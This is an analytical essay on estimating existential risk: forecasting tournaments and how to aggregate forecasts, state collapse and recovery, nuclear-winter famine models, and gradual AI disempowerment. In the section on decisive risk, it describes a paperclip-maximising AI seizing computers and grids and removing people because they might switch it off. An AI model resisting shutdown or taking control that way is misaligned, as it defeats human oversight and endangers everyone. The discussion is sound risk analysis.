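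Nobody can check either method directly against human extinctions. If humanity survives to 2100, that outcome will fit a 0.4% forecast of extinction almost as well as a 6% one, and if it dies out, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Cooke's seed questions therefore have to concern something else, such as past epidemics, and the assessor must assume that people who answer those questions well also forecast extinction well.

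Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest reciprocal scoring as a partial substitute for checking forecasts against outcomes. Organisers assign accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The organisers can then score a prediction about 2100 within days. If the teams cannot collude and expect each other to work hard, each forecaster's best strategy should be to give an honest estimate. A high score shows only that someone understands other forecasters, and Karger and his co-authors recommend treating it as an imperfect proxy for accuracy.

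### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions over short periods, and the rest were specialists in subjects related to existential risk. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the four stages:

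1. Participants made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed them with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate and revision.
4. The merged groups saw other groups' forecasts and arguments, and participants could revise once more.

The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, used reciprocal scoring for later dates, and rewarded good written explanations. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the work. The table gives their median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means more than 10% of people die within five years. The AI rows use only the AI experts' forecasts.

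| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' median forecast of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite rewards for persuasive arguments. The researchers suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

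Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane explanations, describing hastily written notes and replies that took more than a week to arrive, by which time one participant had forgotten the argument. Other readers questioned who had taken part. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Of the experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' 3% forecast may therefore be a poor guide to what others in their professions think.

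The two groups did not disagree mainly about when advanced AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reports that the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, which still left a sixfold gap. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because only some participants answered.) The two groups disagreed about whether an AI could kill everyone, as RAND and its critics later did. Sceptics added that an AI would gain little by hunting down people in remote places, and worried participants added that it might need to succeed only once.

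The participants with the best reciprocal scores were less worried. Among the top-scoring fifth of each group, the median probability of extinction from AI was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. This is weak evidence for the lower figures. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people, and superforecasters scored better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may already have known.

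### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By the time the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* appeared, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

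That favours the experts on AI progress, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts, however, was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual.

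The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved short-term questions and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. Forecasters who are more accurate in the short term may still be more accurate about the long run, but an assessor who gave them more weight, as Cooke's method would, should not expect a very different estimate of extinction risk.

Superforecasters might now want to raise their estimates because AI has advanced faster than they expected. Their conditional forecasts suggest a limit to how much this alone should raise them, since their median rose only to 1% even when they assumed AGI by 2070. To reach the experts' figures, they would also have to change their minds about what AGI would do.

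The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed especially strongly. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their views the most. This is more useful than debating 2100 again, because both sides commit in advance to what would count as a reason to change their minds.

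### The 2026 figures

The institute also runs a panel of experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public who make measurable predictions about AI. In late spring 2026, according to Insider.gr's summary of a Bloomberg article, it asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population. Bloomberg relied partly on the panel in concluding that AI probably won't kill us all but that the odds are worryingly high. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecasts for a catastrophe of roughly this size were four to six times those for extinction, so it would be a serious mistake to treat a forecast of one as a forecast of the other.

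AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026 but had collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the events that have since alarmed people. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that researchers gave a mean estimate of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median had been 5% in 2023.

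The question's wording combines a survival outcome with a civilizational one. Someone who gave extinction a 1% chance and permanent disempowerment without extinction a 9% chance would answer 10%, as would someone who gave extinction a 10% chance and disempowerment without extinction no chance. The 2023 version, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes in full, also had no deadline. The table shows how much these definitions vary.

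| Group | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | The same | 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptical group, follow-up study | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, follow-up study | The same | 2100 | 20% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None in the 2023 wording | 10% |

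It is hard to know whom the AI Impacts survey represents. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues, and about 10% responded. Of the 1,489 who answered some version of the extinction question, 51% put the chance at 10% or more. Those roughly 760 people correspond to 4% of the addresses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

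The subject of a survey may also affect who responds. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics did the same, the survey's results are too high. By contrast, people who came to a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average answer of 50.5% to a slightly modified version of the AI Impacts question before the event began.

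### Combining forecasts

Suppose five forecasters give extinction probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The median is 1% and the mean is 7.3%. A third summary, the geometric mean of odds, starts by turning each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). The assessor multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back:

(0.001001 × 0.005025 × 0.010101 × 0.052632 × 0.428571)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0163

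0.0163 ÷ 1.0163 ≈ 1.6%

All three are reasonable summaries, and they respond very differently when one forecaster takes a more extreme view.

| Summary | Original forecasts | Highest rises from 30% to 90% | Lowest falls from 0.1% to one in a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Mean | 7.3% | 19.3% | 7.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.9% | 0.4% |

The mean suits an assessor who thinks one of the five forecasters has the right figure but has no idea which. It depends heavily on the highest forecast, which here supplies 6 of the 7.3 percentage points. The median is appropriate if extreme forecasts carry little information beyond which side of the middle they fall on. It limits the influence of a careless or attention-seeking forecaster, but also of one who has noticed something the others missed. The geometric mean treats errors as multiplicative and about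 equally likely in either direction, so that being ten times too low is as bad as being ten times too high. It gives real weight to a forecaster's distinction between one in a thousand and one in a million, but a single forecast of zero makes the result zero.

The choice of summary can change the decision. If a precaution is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds 2%, the mean of these five forecasts justifies it, but the other two summaries do not. An assessor should therefore choose the summary before seeing the forecasts and publish the individual forecasts with it. If all five forecasters relied on the same mistaken paper, no method of combining their answers will help much.

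### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think governments should not base policy on these forecasts. Insurers can estimate risk from records of many similar cases, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids partly from physical theory, but there is no such record or comparable theory for extinction by AI. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as little better than guessing unless the forecasters have shown skill at predicting this kind of event. They also argue that a government needs to justify restrictions to citizens who may reasonably reject the guess.

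They argue in part that ordinary scoring barely penalises people who exaggerate small risks. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is 0.1% does only 0.000081 worse on average than one who says 0.1%. Saying 60% when the true chance is 70% worsens the average score by 0.01, more than 100 times as much. A forecaster could therefore have a good record on everyday questions and still overstate tiny probabilities tenfold. Detecting this would take a lot of evidence, because even if 300 independent events each had a 1% chance, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them happened.

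The usual reply is that refusing to state a probability doesn't remove it from the decision. In the earlier example, a $1 billion precaution removes a tenth of the risk of extinction and is worth buying if that risk is above 1.25 in a million. A government that accepts the other figures but refuses to pay is acting as if the risk were below that threshold. If it stated a probability, critics could at least dispute it.

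This reply is correct, but it doesn't justify relying on the published forecasts. A government's refusal to take a precaution implies at most an upper limit on the probability, and the government may refuse because it doubts that the precaution would work. Narayanan and Kapoor could also accept that every decision implies a probability but deny that a survey is a good way to find it.

How reliable a forecast needs to be depends on the decision. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI is about 3,000 times the threshold for the $1 billion precaution. If such a precaution existed for AI, it would be worth buying even if the forecast were a thousand times too high. Halting an industry at a cost of $10 trillion to remove half the risk had a threshold of 1 in 400, or 0.25%. The superforecasters' median is just above that, the AI experts' 3% is well above it, and the sceptical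 group's 0.12% is below it. (The sceptics' figure also covers existential catastrophes other than extinction, so their figure for extinction alone would be even lower.) For that decision, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is very strong, because the answer depends on which group the government trusts.

Clancy found the same problem when he asked whether faster science would do more good than harm, given that it might help terrorists engineer viruses. He estimated that the experts' forecasts implied an annual risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. In one version of his model, someone who used the experts' figures and valued the future at more than 100 years of present welfare would not want to accelerate science. With the superforecasters' figures, only someone who valued the distant future far more highly would reach that conclusion. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters,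 and thinks critics of the tournament's forecasts have to explain why they shouldn't be the default. That is fair when nobody has a better estimate, but the forecasts could still be bad even if they are the best available.

A forecast is not independent evidence. If forecasters lower their estimates after reading RAND's analysis of nuclear war, an assessor who cites both the analysis and the new forecast counts the same argument twice. Beard, Rowe and Fox's ratings of estimation methods can help an assessor choose how to elicit a judgement, but the assessor still needs to test the reasons behind that judgement like any others.

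A probability of extinction also does not determine what people should do about the risk. After the tournament, both groups gave AI the largest share of an imaginary extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, even though the superforecasters thought extinction from AI was very unlikely. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone could hold that view whether they put the risk of extinction at 1% or 30%, or because they worry about dangers that would kill no one.

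## Assessing collapse and the chance of recovery

Collapse is a large and lasting loss of the capacities that sustain a society, such as growing and distributing food, enforcing laws and passing on technical knowledge. Some societies recover, so to show that a technology threatens civilization with permanent collapse, an assessor needs evidence both that it could cause a collapse and that the survivors would fail to rebuild.

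### What is lost, how much, how widely and for how long

CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, distinguishes collapses from milder political changes. In a collapse, a society loses a significant amount of its population and capital, over a substantial territory, for a prolonged period. An assessor has to replace "significant", "substantial" and "prolonged" with measurable thresholds. "Global collapse" might mean, for example, that electricity generation falls by at least 70% in countries with most of the world's people and stays that low for 20 years. A month-long worldwide blackout would not meet this test, and neither would the permanent ruin of one country.

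The assessor also has to say which capacities are lost, because they do not always fail together. Somalia had no effective central government for most of the two decades after 1991, yet people kept trading and herding livestock, and even built mobile phone networks.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply a formula from disaster research to threats of this size:

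risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of harm. A vulnerability is a weakness in society that makes the harm more likely to overwhelm it, and exposure is where and how the two meet. An earthquake is a hazard, a building that falls down when shaken is a vulnerability, and putting the building in an earthquake zone creates the exposure. Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula is useful mainly as a reminder that reducing any one of them reduces the risk. A government cannot prevent solar storms, but it can make the electricity grid less vulnerable to them.

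Liu and his co-authors sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them:

- Ontological vulnerabilities come with being human, such as the need for food, water and air.
- Passive ones come from failing to build a defence, such as a system for deflecting asteroids.
- Active ones come from what people have built, such as highly centralised power grids or farms that all grow the same few staple crops.
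- Intentional ones exist because somebody wants them. An intelligence agency may keep quiet about a flaw in widely used software so that it can attack a rival later.

Laws can do little about the first kind but much more about the last. Liu and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on spectacular hazards and neglected "boring apocalypses", in which a fragile society collapses slowly or after a minor shock. The criticism is fair, but almost every weakness in a society makes it more vulnerable in some way, so an assessor still has to show which weaknesses could turn a bad year into a collapse.

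Avin, Wintle and colleagues provide a more demanding test in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*. For each scenario, they ask which critical system would fail, how the failure would spread around the world, and why people would not prevent or limit it. If an asteroid hit the Earth, the food system could fail because dust spread through the atmosphere and blocked sunlight, and people would have failed to prevent this because they had no means to deflect the asteroid. A regional crop failure also damages a critical system, but it is not a global catastrophe unless something spreads the damage around the world.

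Failures can spread through air and water, through things that copy themselves, such as viruses and computer worms, and through human networks such as airlines. Prevention can fail because individuals misjudge a danger, because institutions have bad incentives, or because governments do not cooperate. Avin and his co-authors give the example of the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, where the authorities responsible for supervising the nuclear industry also had to promote it.

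### How one failure can cause others

A cyberattack, Avin and his co-authors suggest, could spread at the speed of digital communication, disrupting power plants and mines and shutting down health and security systems. An invented example shows how such an attack might go on to affect food, finance and government:

1. **Power.** Malicious software shuts down power stations in several large countries and damages equipment that takes months to replace.
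2. **Food.** Refrigerators, water pumps and filling stations stop working. Lorries run out of diesel, and supermarkets, which hold only a few days' stock of many goods, begin to empty.
3. **Finance.** Card payments and bank transfers fail. Companies cannot pay their staff or suppliers, including the contractors who are repairing the grid.
4. **Government.** Tax revenue falls just as more people need help. If police officers go unpaid and people stop believing that rations will arrive, the state may be unable to protect food convoys and repair crews.

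The last two steps make the first one worse, because a grid is hard to repair without money or public order. But every step also has safeguards. Hospitals have generators, central banks can distribute cash, and armies can ration fuel. The outcome depends largely on whether people can repair systems faster than others fail.

A simple model shows how sensitive a cascade can be to the links between systems. Suppose that each failure causes R further failures on average. If R is less than 1, the expected total, counting the first failure, is:

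1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 20 when R is 0.95. When R is 1 or more, the total in the model has no limit, although a real network has a finite number of parts that can fail. Connecting systems a little more closely can therefore make the expected cascade much larger.

In April 2025 nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Trains stopped and many card payments failed, but operators restored most of the supply within a day, partly with electricity from France and Morocco. Neighbouring countries could not provide that help in a global blackout, so the quick recovery is weak evidence about how long one would last.

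### What the lifespans of states show

States have existed for about 5,000 years and many have ended, so they provide far more cases to study than global catastrophes do. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) describes start and end dates for more than 440 states, from the first Egyptian dynasties to 2021. He defines a state as central institutions that take resources from the people of a territory by coercion and impose rules on them. To qualify, a state had to rule continuously over more than a single city, and its authority could not rely on one leader's charisma.

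Kemp and an assistant started from existing collections, including surveys of empires and the Seshat databank of historical societies, and checked most entries against other literature. They used the dates that experts generally accept, and gave a lowest and a highest estimate where experts disagreed. They excluded 30 societies because it was unclear whether they were states or because their dates were too uncertain. These include the Maya, the Indus Valley civilization and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), which are some of the best-known examples in popular books about collapse.

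*The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by Kemp, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and others, uses the dataset to test whether states become more fragile as they age. Kemp describes the work in Bangladesh Post's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), a reprint of a BBC article. The team analysed 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800 and, separately, 291 societies from Seshat. They used survival analysis, which estimates how likely a state of a given age is to end soon. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that age made no difference, so an empire was as likely to end in its first year as in its hundredth.

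In both larger samples, however, the risk rose over about the first two centuries and then stayed roughly level. The same trend appeared when the researchers left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because they depend on one family.

As an invented example, suppose a state's risk of ending is 0.2% a year when it is founded, rises steadily to 0.8% by age 200, and then stays there. A new state would have about a 70% chance of surviving a century, but a 200-year-old state would have about a 45% chance of surviving another. If the risk were a constant 0.5% a year, the chance would be about 61% at any age.

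The evidence that states age is that their risk of ending rises during their first two centuries. An average lifespan of 200 years is not evidence of ageing, because states with a constant risk of 0.5% a year would also last 200 years on average. The title of Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) could therefore mislead someone who reads only the title, although the article explains the result correctly.

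There are two reasons to be cautious about that rise. The two samples overlap, because Seshat was one of the sources for Kemp's dataset, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Historians are also less likely to know about a state that failed within a few years, or to agree that it was a state. Omitting such states would make young states look safer than they were.

A more serious problem for assessing collapse is what the researchers counted as an end. Kemp warns that his dates include Rome's change from republic to empire and Chinese dynasties that fell to coups or warlords. CSER offers a stricter version of the dataset, in which a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years. But a conquered country can keep its cities, farms and writing. Neither version separates such cases from a collapse like that of Mycenaean Greece, which lost its government,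 writing, monumental buildings and many of its people. The rise in risk is therefore evidence about how long governments last and can't be used to estimate the rate of civilizational collapse.

Some archaeological evidence suggests a possible warning sign of collapse. The maize-farming Pueblo societies of the American south-west went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. In each one, population, maize growing and town life declined and violence increased. According to Bangladesh Post, populations recovered more slowly from shocks such as droughts just before these collapses, and the first farmers of Europe showed the same pattern, which scientists call "critical slowing down". The press release *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023) describes the underlying idea that even a moderate shock can tip an aged society into a different condition. Assessors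 could look for this sign today by measuring how long harvests or power grids take to return to normal after a disruption, but nobody has shown that this would predict the collapse of an industrial society.

Scheffer argues in a University of Exeter press release that the mechanisms that destabilised past societies are still relevant, since unfairness and scarcity can still cause discontent and violence. Kemp is less sure that the world system follows the same pattern. It makes sense to check for possible causes seen in the past, such as rising inequality or soil loss, but it is much harder to justify applying past rates of collapse to the present. A modern country can import grain when its harvest fails, which many ancient states could not do on any significant scale, but the 2008 financial crisis showed how quickly trouble in one country can now reach others. There is also no past collapse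 of a global industrial civilization from which to estimate a rate, since the current one is the first.

### Modelling famine after a nuclear war

When there is no similar case in history, researchers can link models of the separate steps. In 2022 Lili Xia and her co-authors used this method to study nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow if soot from burning cities rose high into the atmosphere and blocked sunlight. They assumed a number of weapons and an amount of soot, then used a climate model to estimate how much temperature, sunlight and rainfall would decrease. They used crop and fishery models to estimate harvests and catches under those conditions, converted the results into calories for each country, and calculated how many people each country could feed.

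The first five scenarios in the table are wars between India and Pakistan. In the last, the United States and its allies fight Russia, and China is also attacked.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | People killed directly | People without food after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.43 billion |
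| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.08 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.51 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.34 billion |

With 5 million tonnes of soot, the calories from the main crops fell by an average of 7% over the first five years, which would be the largest drop since global records began in 1961. They fell by up to 50% with 47 million tonnes and by around 90% with 150 million. The worst losses were far from the equator in the northern hemisphere. In the scenario with 27 million tonnes, calories from crops and fish fell by less than 10% in India and Pakistan, but by 30% to 86% in China, Russia, the United States, France, North Korea and the United Kingdom, none of which had taken part in the war.

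The last column of the table assumes that countries stop trading food, that people eat half of the grain that would have gone to livestock, and that each country feeds as many people as it can on 1,911 kilocalories a day, leaving the rest with nothing. In the table, 2.51 billion people have no food after 47 million tonnes of soot. The same harvests would feed everyone if the whole world shared its food equally, wasted none at home and ate all the crops now fed to animals. In the 150-million-tonne scenario, people have much less room to adapt, and ending household waste would reduce the number without food only to 5.08 billion.

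These figures could be too high or too low. They leave out hardier crops, greenhouses and new foods, all of which could save lives, but they also assume that each country rations its food with perfect efficiency and that nobody dies in fighting over it.

The amount of soot is uncertain too. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts the work of Xia's team with that of Reisner's team, who predict that less soot would form and spread, with milder effects. Large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 sent smoke into the stratosphere, and it travelled around the world. This supports one step in the chain. But those fires produced at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, and the smallest scenario in the table involves 250 times as much.

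*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, a study of diets people could live on after such a disaster, says the unknowns include the number of cities hit, the smoke they would produce and the share of soot that would reach the upper atmosphere. If each were half as large as an assessor had assumed, the soot would fall to an eighth, from 150 million tonnes to about 19 million, which is close to the second row of the table.

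The study also lists the effects on industry, energy and trade among its uncertainties. An assessor can use a famine model to estimate how many people would go hungry, but needs other evidence to judge whether banks, courts and factories would survive. The cooling would last about a decade, so the claim that civilization would never recover needs a separate argument.

### Whether survivors could rebuild

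Researchers including Luisa Rodriguez and Haydn Belfield have asked whether survivors of a collapse would recover. Recovery depends mainly on how many people survive, what they know, and whether they can get enough food and fuel.

Even in the worst scenario in the table, about a billion of the model's 6.7 billion people survive, roughly the world's population in 1800. A disaster that killed 99.9% of today's population would leave eight million people, perhaps about as many as were alive when farming began. Those early people knew how to live off the land, but eight million survivors scattered among ruined cities might not, and many could die in the first years.

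Those who got through that period would have a good chance of lasting long enough to rebuild. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors put the probable upper limit on natural extinction at 1 in 87,000 a year. At that rate, the chance of extinction during a 1,000-year recovery would be only about 1.1%. That limit applies fairly well to survivors with simple tools, because it comes from a period when people mostly lived that way. It is less reassuring if the disaster leaves a ruined climate or an engineered disease.

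Survivors would also have knowledge that earlier people lacked. They could learn from books and by taking machines apart, and knowing that germs cause disease would spare them centuries of mistakes. Other knowledge would be harder to keep. Digital records could not be read without working computers, and a manual cannot replace engineers with years of practice or the thousands of suppliers that a chip factory depends on.

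After Mycenaean Greece collapsed, the Greeks lost writing for about four centuries, then began to write again with an alphabet adapted from the Phoenicians. A society can therefore recover even a skill it has lost completely. But the Greeks had literate neighbours to learn from, just as Spain and Portugal had neighbours with electricity, and a society might have no such neighbours after a global collapse.

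Pessimists about recovery often point to a shortage of fuel. The first industrial societies burned coal from close to the surface, and miners have since removed much of the easiest coal to reach. Survivors could still use the coal left in open-pit mines, build simple water-powered machinery, and make charcoal, which some Brazilian ironworks burn today. They could also salvage refined metal from ruined buildings, which would take much less energy than extracting it from ore. But making charcoal takes a lot of land, which people might need for food, and no country has industrialised on a large scale without fossil fuels. Overall, scarce fuel is more likely to slow recovery than to prevent it.

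Farming is a more hopeful case. People in several parts of the world invented it independently and without modern seeds, so survivors with domesticated plants and animals could probably start again. One main objection is that they all did so as the last ice age ended or afterwards, when the climate was relatively warm and stable, and a severe enough disaster could end those conditions. Another is that modern farms rely on manufactured fertiliser and often on hybrid seeds, whose offspring may yield much less.

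Some countries might avoid collapse. Xia's team found that Australia and New Zealand would lose much less food than most countries, although both would probably receive many refugees. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could feed itself in a nuclear winter. The researchers assumed that all foreign trade would stop, even with Australia, and ignored stored food awaiting export because it would soon run out. A country that kept its people fed could also keep its schools, engineers and laws, and later help other countries. It would still have to find replacements for imported machinery, medicines and fuel.

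Based on these arguments, survivors would probably return to farming and towns after most collapses. The case for a return to industry is much weaker, because industry has begun without outside examples only once. An assessor who calls recovery likely should therefore specify whether that means a return to farming and towns or to industry.

### Combining the two probabilities

As in Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, an assessor multiplies the chance of collapse by the chance that recovery then fails. Suppose that two assessors both put the chance of collapse at 10% but disagree about recovery:

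| Chance of collapse | Chance that recovery fails | Chance of permanent loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 20% | 2% |

They agree about the technology and how dangerous it is, but their final figures differ by a factor of 20. Further research on cyberattacks or soot would resolve that disagreement only if it changed their views about recovery.

A single figure for failed recovery can also hide large differences between collapses. Suppose that the 10% consists of a 9% chance of a moderate collapse, from which recovery fails 0.1% of the time, and a 1% chance of a severe one, from which it fails half the time. The chance of permanent loss is then:

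0.09 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0051

The total is about 0.5%, and the severe collapse accounts for 98% of it. An assessor might estimate the chance of recovery from the moderate collapse alone, perhaps because history contains more examples of that kind. The total would then be 0.01%, about 50 times too low.

Recovery plans may fail in the worst collapses. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that preventing a catastrophe and recovering from it may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. For example, a government might rely on its national grid to run emergency communications and keep its seed bank cold. An attack that disabled the grid for long enough could then cause a collapse and destroy some of the seeds that survivors would need.

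## Assessing gradual changes that may become irreversible

A gradual loss of control might have no starting date and no victims to count, unlike a famine or a blackout. Suppose that over 20 years a government lets AI systems sort benefit claims, then decide them, then draft the rules for deciding them. Each step saves money and kills nobody. Historians might later agree that citizens had lost control of the benefits system but be unable to say in which year it happened.

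*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces this kind of risk to many agents at once, with no single defining event. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that the decisions to delegate are local and often rational. An assessor therefore has no past events from which to calculate a rate. Sienicki and Sienicki's formula counts this kind of loss separately from catastrophes.

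### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event. The usual example is a superintelligent AI that, to make as many paperclips as possible, takes over computers, factories and power grids and removes people because they might switch it off. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to withstand shocks, until one shock causes an irreversible collapse.

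In the paperclip scenario, a single system that can reach every part of society causes all the damage. In the accumulative scenario, many ordinary AI systems each damage one part of society, and the damage spreads and grows through the links between parts. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the combined effect can be irreversible.

Her main scenario takes place in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices are everywhere:

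1. **Manipulation.** Fake videos and personalised propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible.
2. **Insecurity.** Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that can attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and people can no longer tell real documents from fabricated ones.
3. **Surveillance and loss of trust.** Democracies and dictatorships alike watch their citizens, who start to censor themselves.
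4. **Economic instability.** Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American-led and a Chinese-led bloc.
5. **Loss of rights.** AI systems profile people unfairly, and nobody has to answer for it.
6. **The trigger.** An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust their governments or each other cannot organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

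The scenario ends in a sudden disaster, a cascade like those in the previous section, but the loss of resilience beforehand is gradual. An assessor could test this part of the scenario by checking whether places with less public trust or more unequal incomes take longer to recover from similar blackouts.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This example supports her claim that trouble would spread, but not that it would be permanent, since most of those economies recovered. Her scenario describes how a collapse might happen but doesn't explain why nobody would rebuild.

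### Institutions that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), describes a slower process that need not end in a crash. In their account, people influence large institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and also because institutions need them to work, pay taxes, fight and obey. If AI systems did most of these things, both kinds of influence would weaken, and institutions would have less reason to serve people's interests.

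Labour receives about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of that income. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did the work, wages would shrink and companies would earn more by selling to the machines' owners or to AI systems than to workers. A firm that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to faster rivals. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not be good evidence that workers were safe.

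Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems could write, recommend and pass on ideas without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies would then imitate the character after a few lines of prompting.

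States depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to rentier states, which live largely on income from oil or similar sources and are freer to ignore their citizens. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders, a risk that a ruler with automated security forces would not face.

Kulveit and colleagues think that using one of these systems to correct another could shift the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would no longer be poor, but they would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for its revenue. Owning shares in AI companies may not be enough either. The paper cites Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution with most of the wealth but lost power to entrepreneurs.

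People could lose out to different degrees. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but have less and less control over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them.

The weakest step in this argument is the claim that institutions will respond to people less as they need them less. Norway found large oil reserves in 1969 and remained a democracy. Many governments spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work and no fighting but do vote. These cases show that deliberate influence can protect people whose labour an institution doesn't need. They are only a partial test, though, because no state has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people. Norway still needs workers and soldiers, and pensioners live in countries where most adults work.

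### Delegation and the figures on AI-written code

A claim of permanent disempowerment combines four claims that need separate evidence: people are delegating tasks to AI, human influence is falling, the effects reinforce one another, and reversal is no longer realistic.

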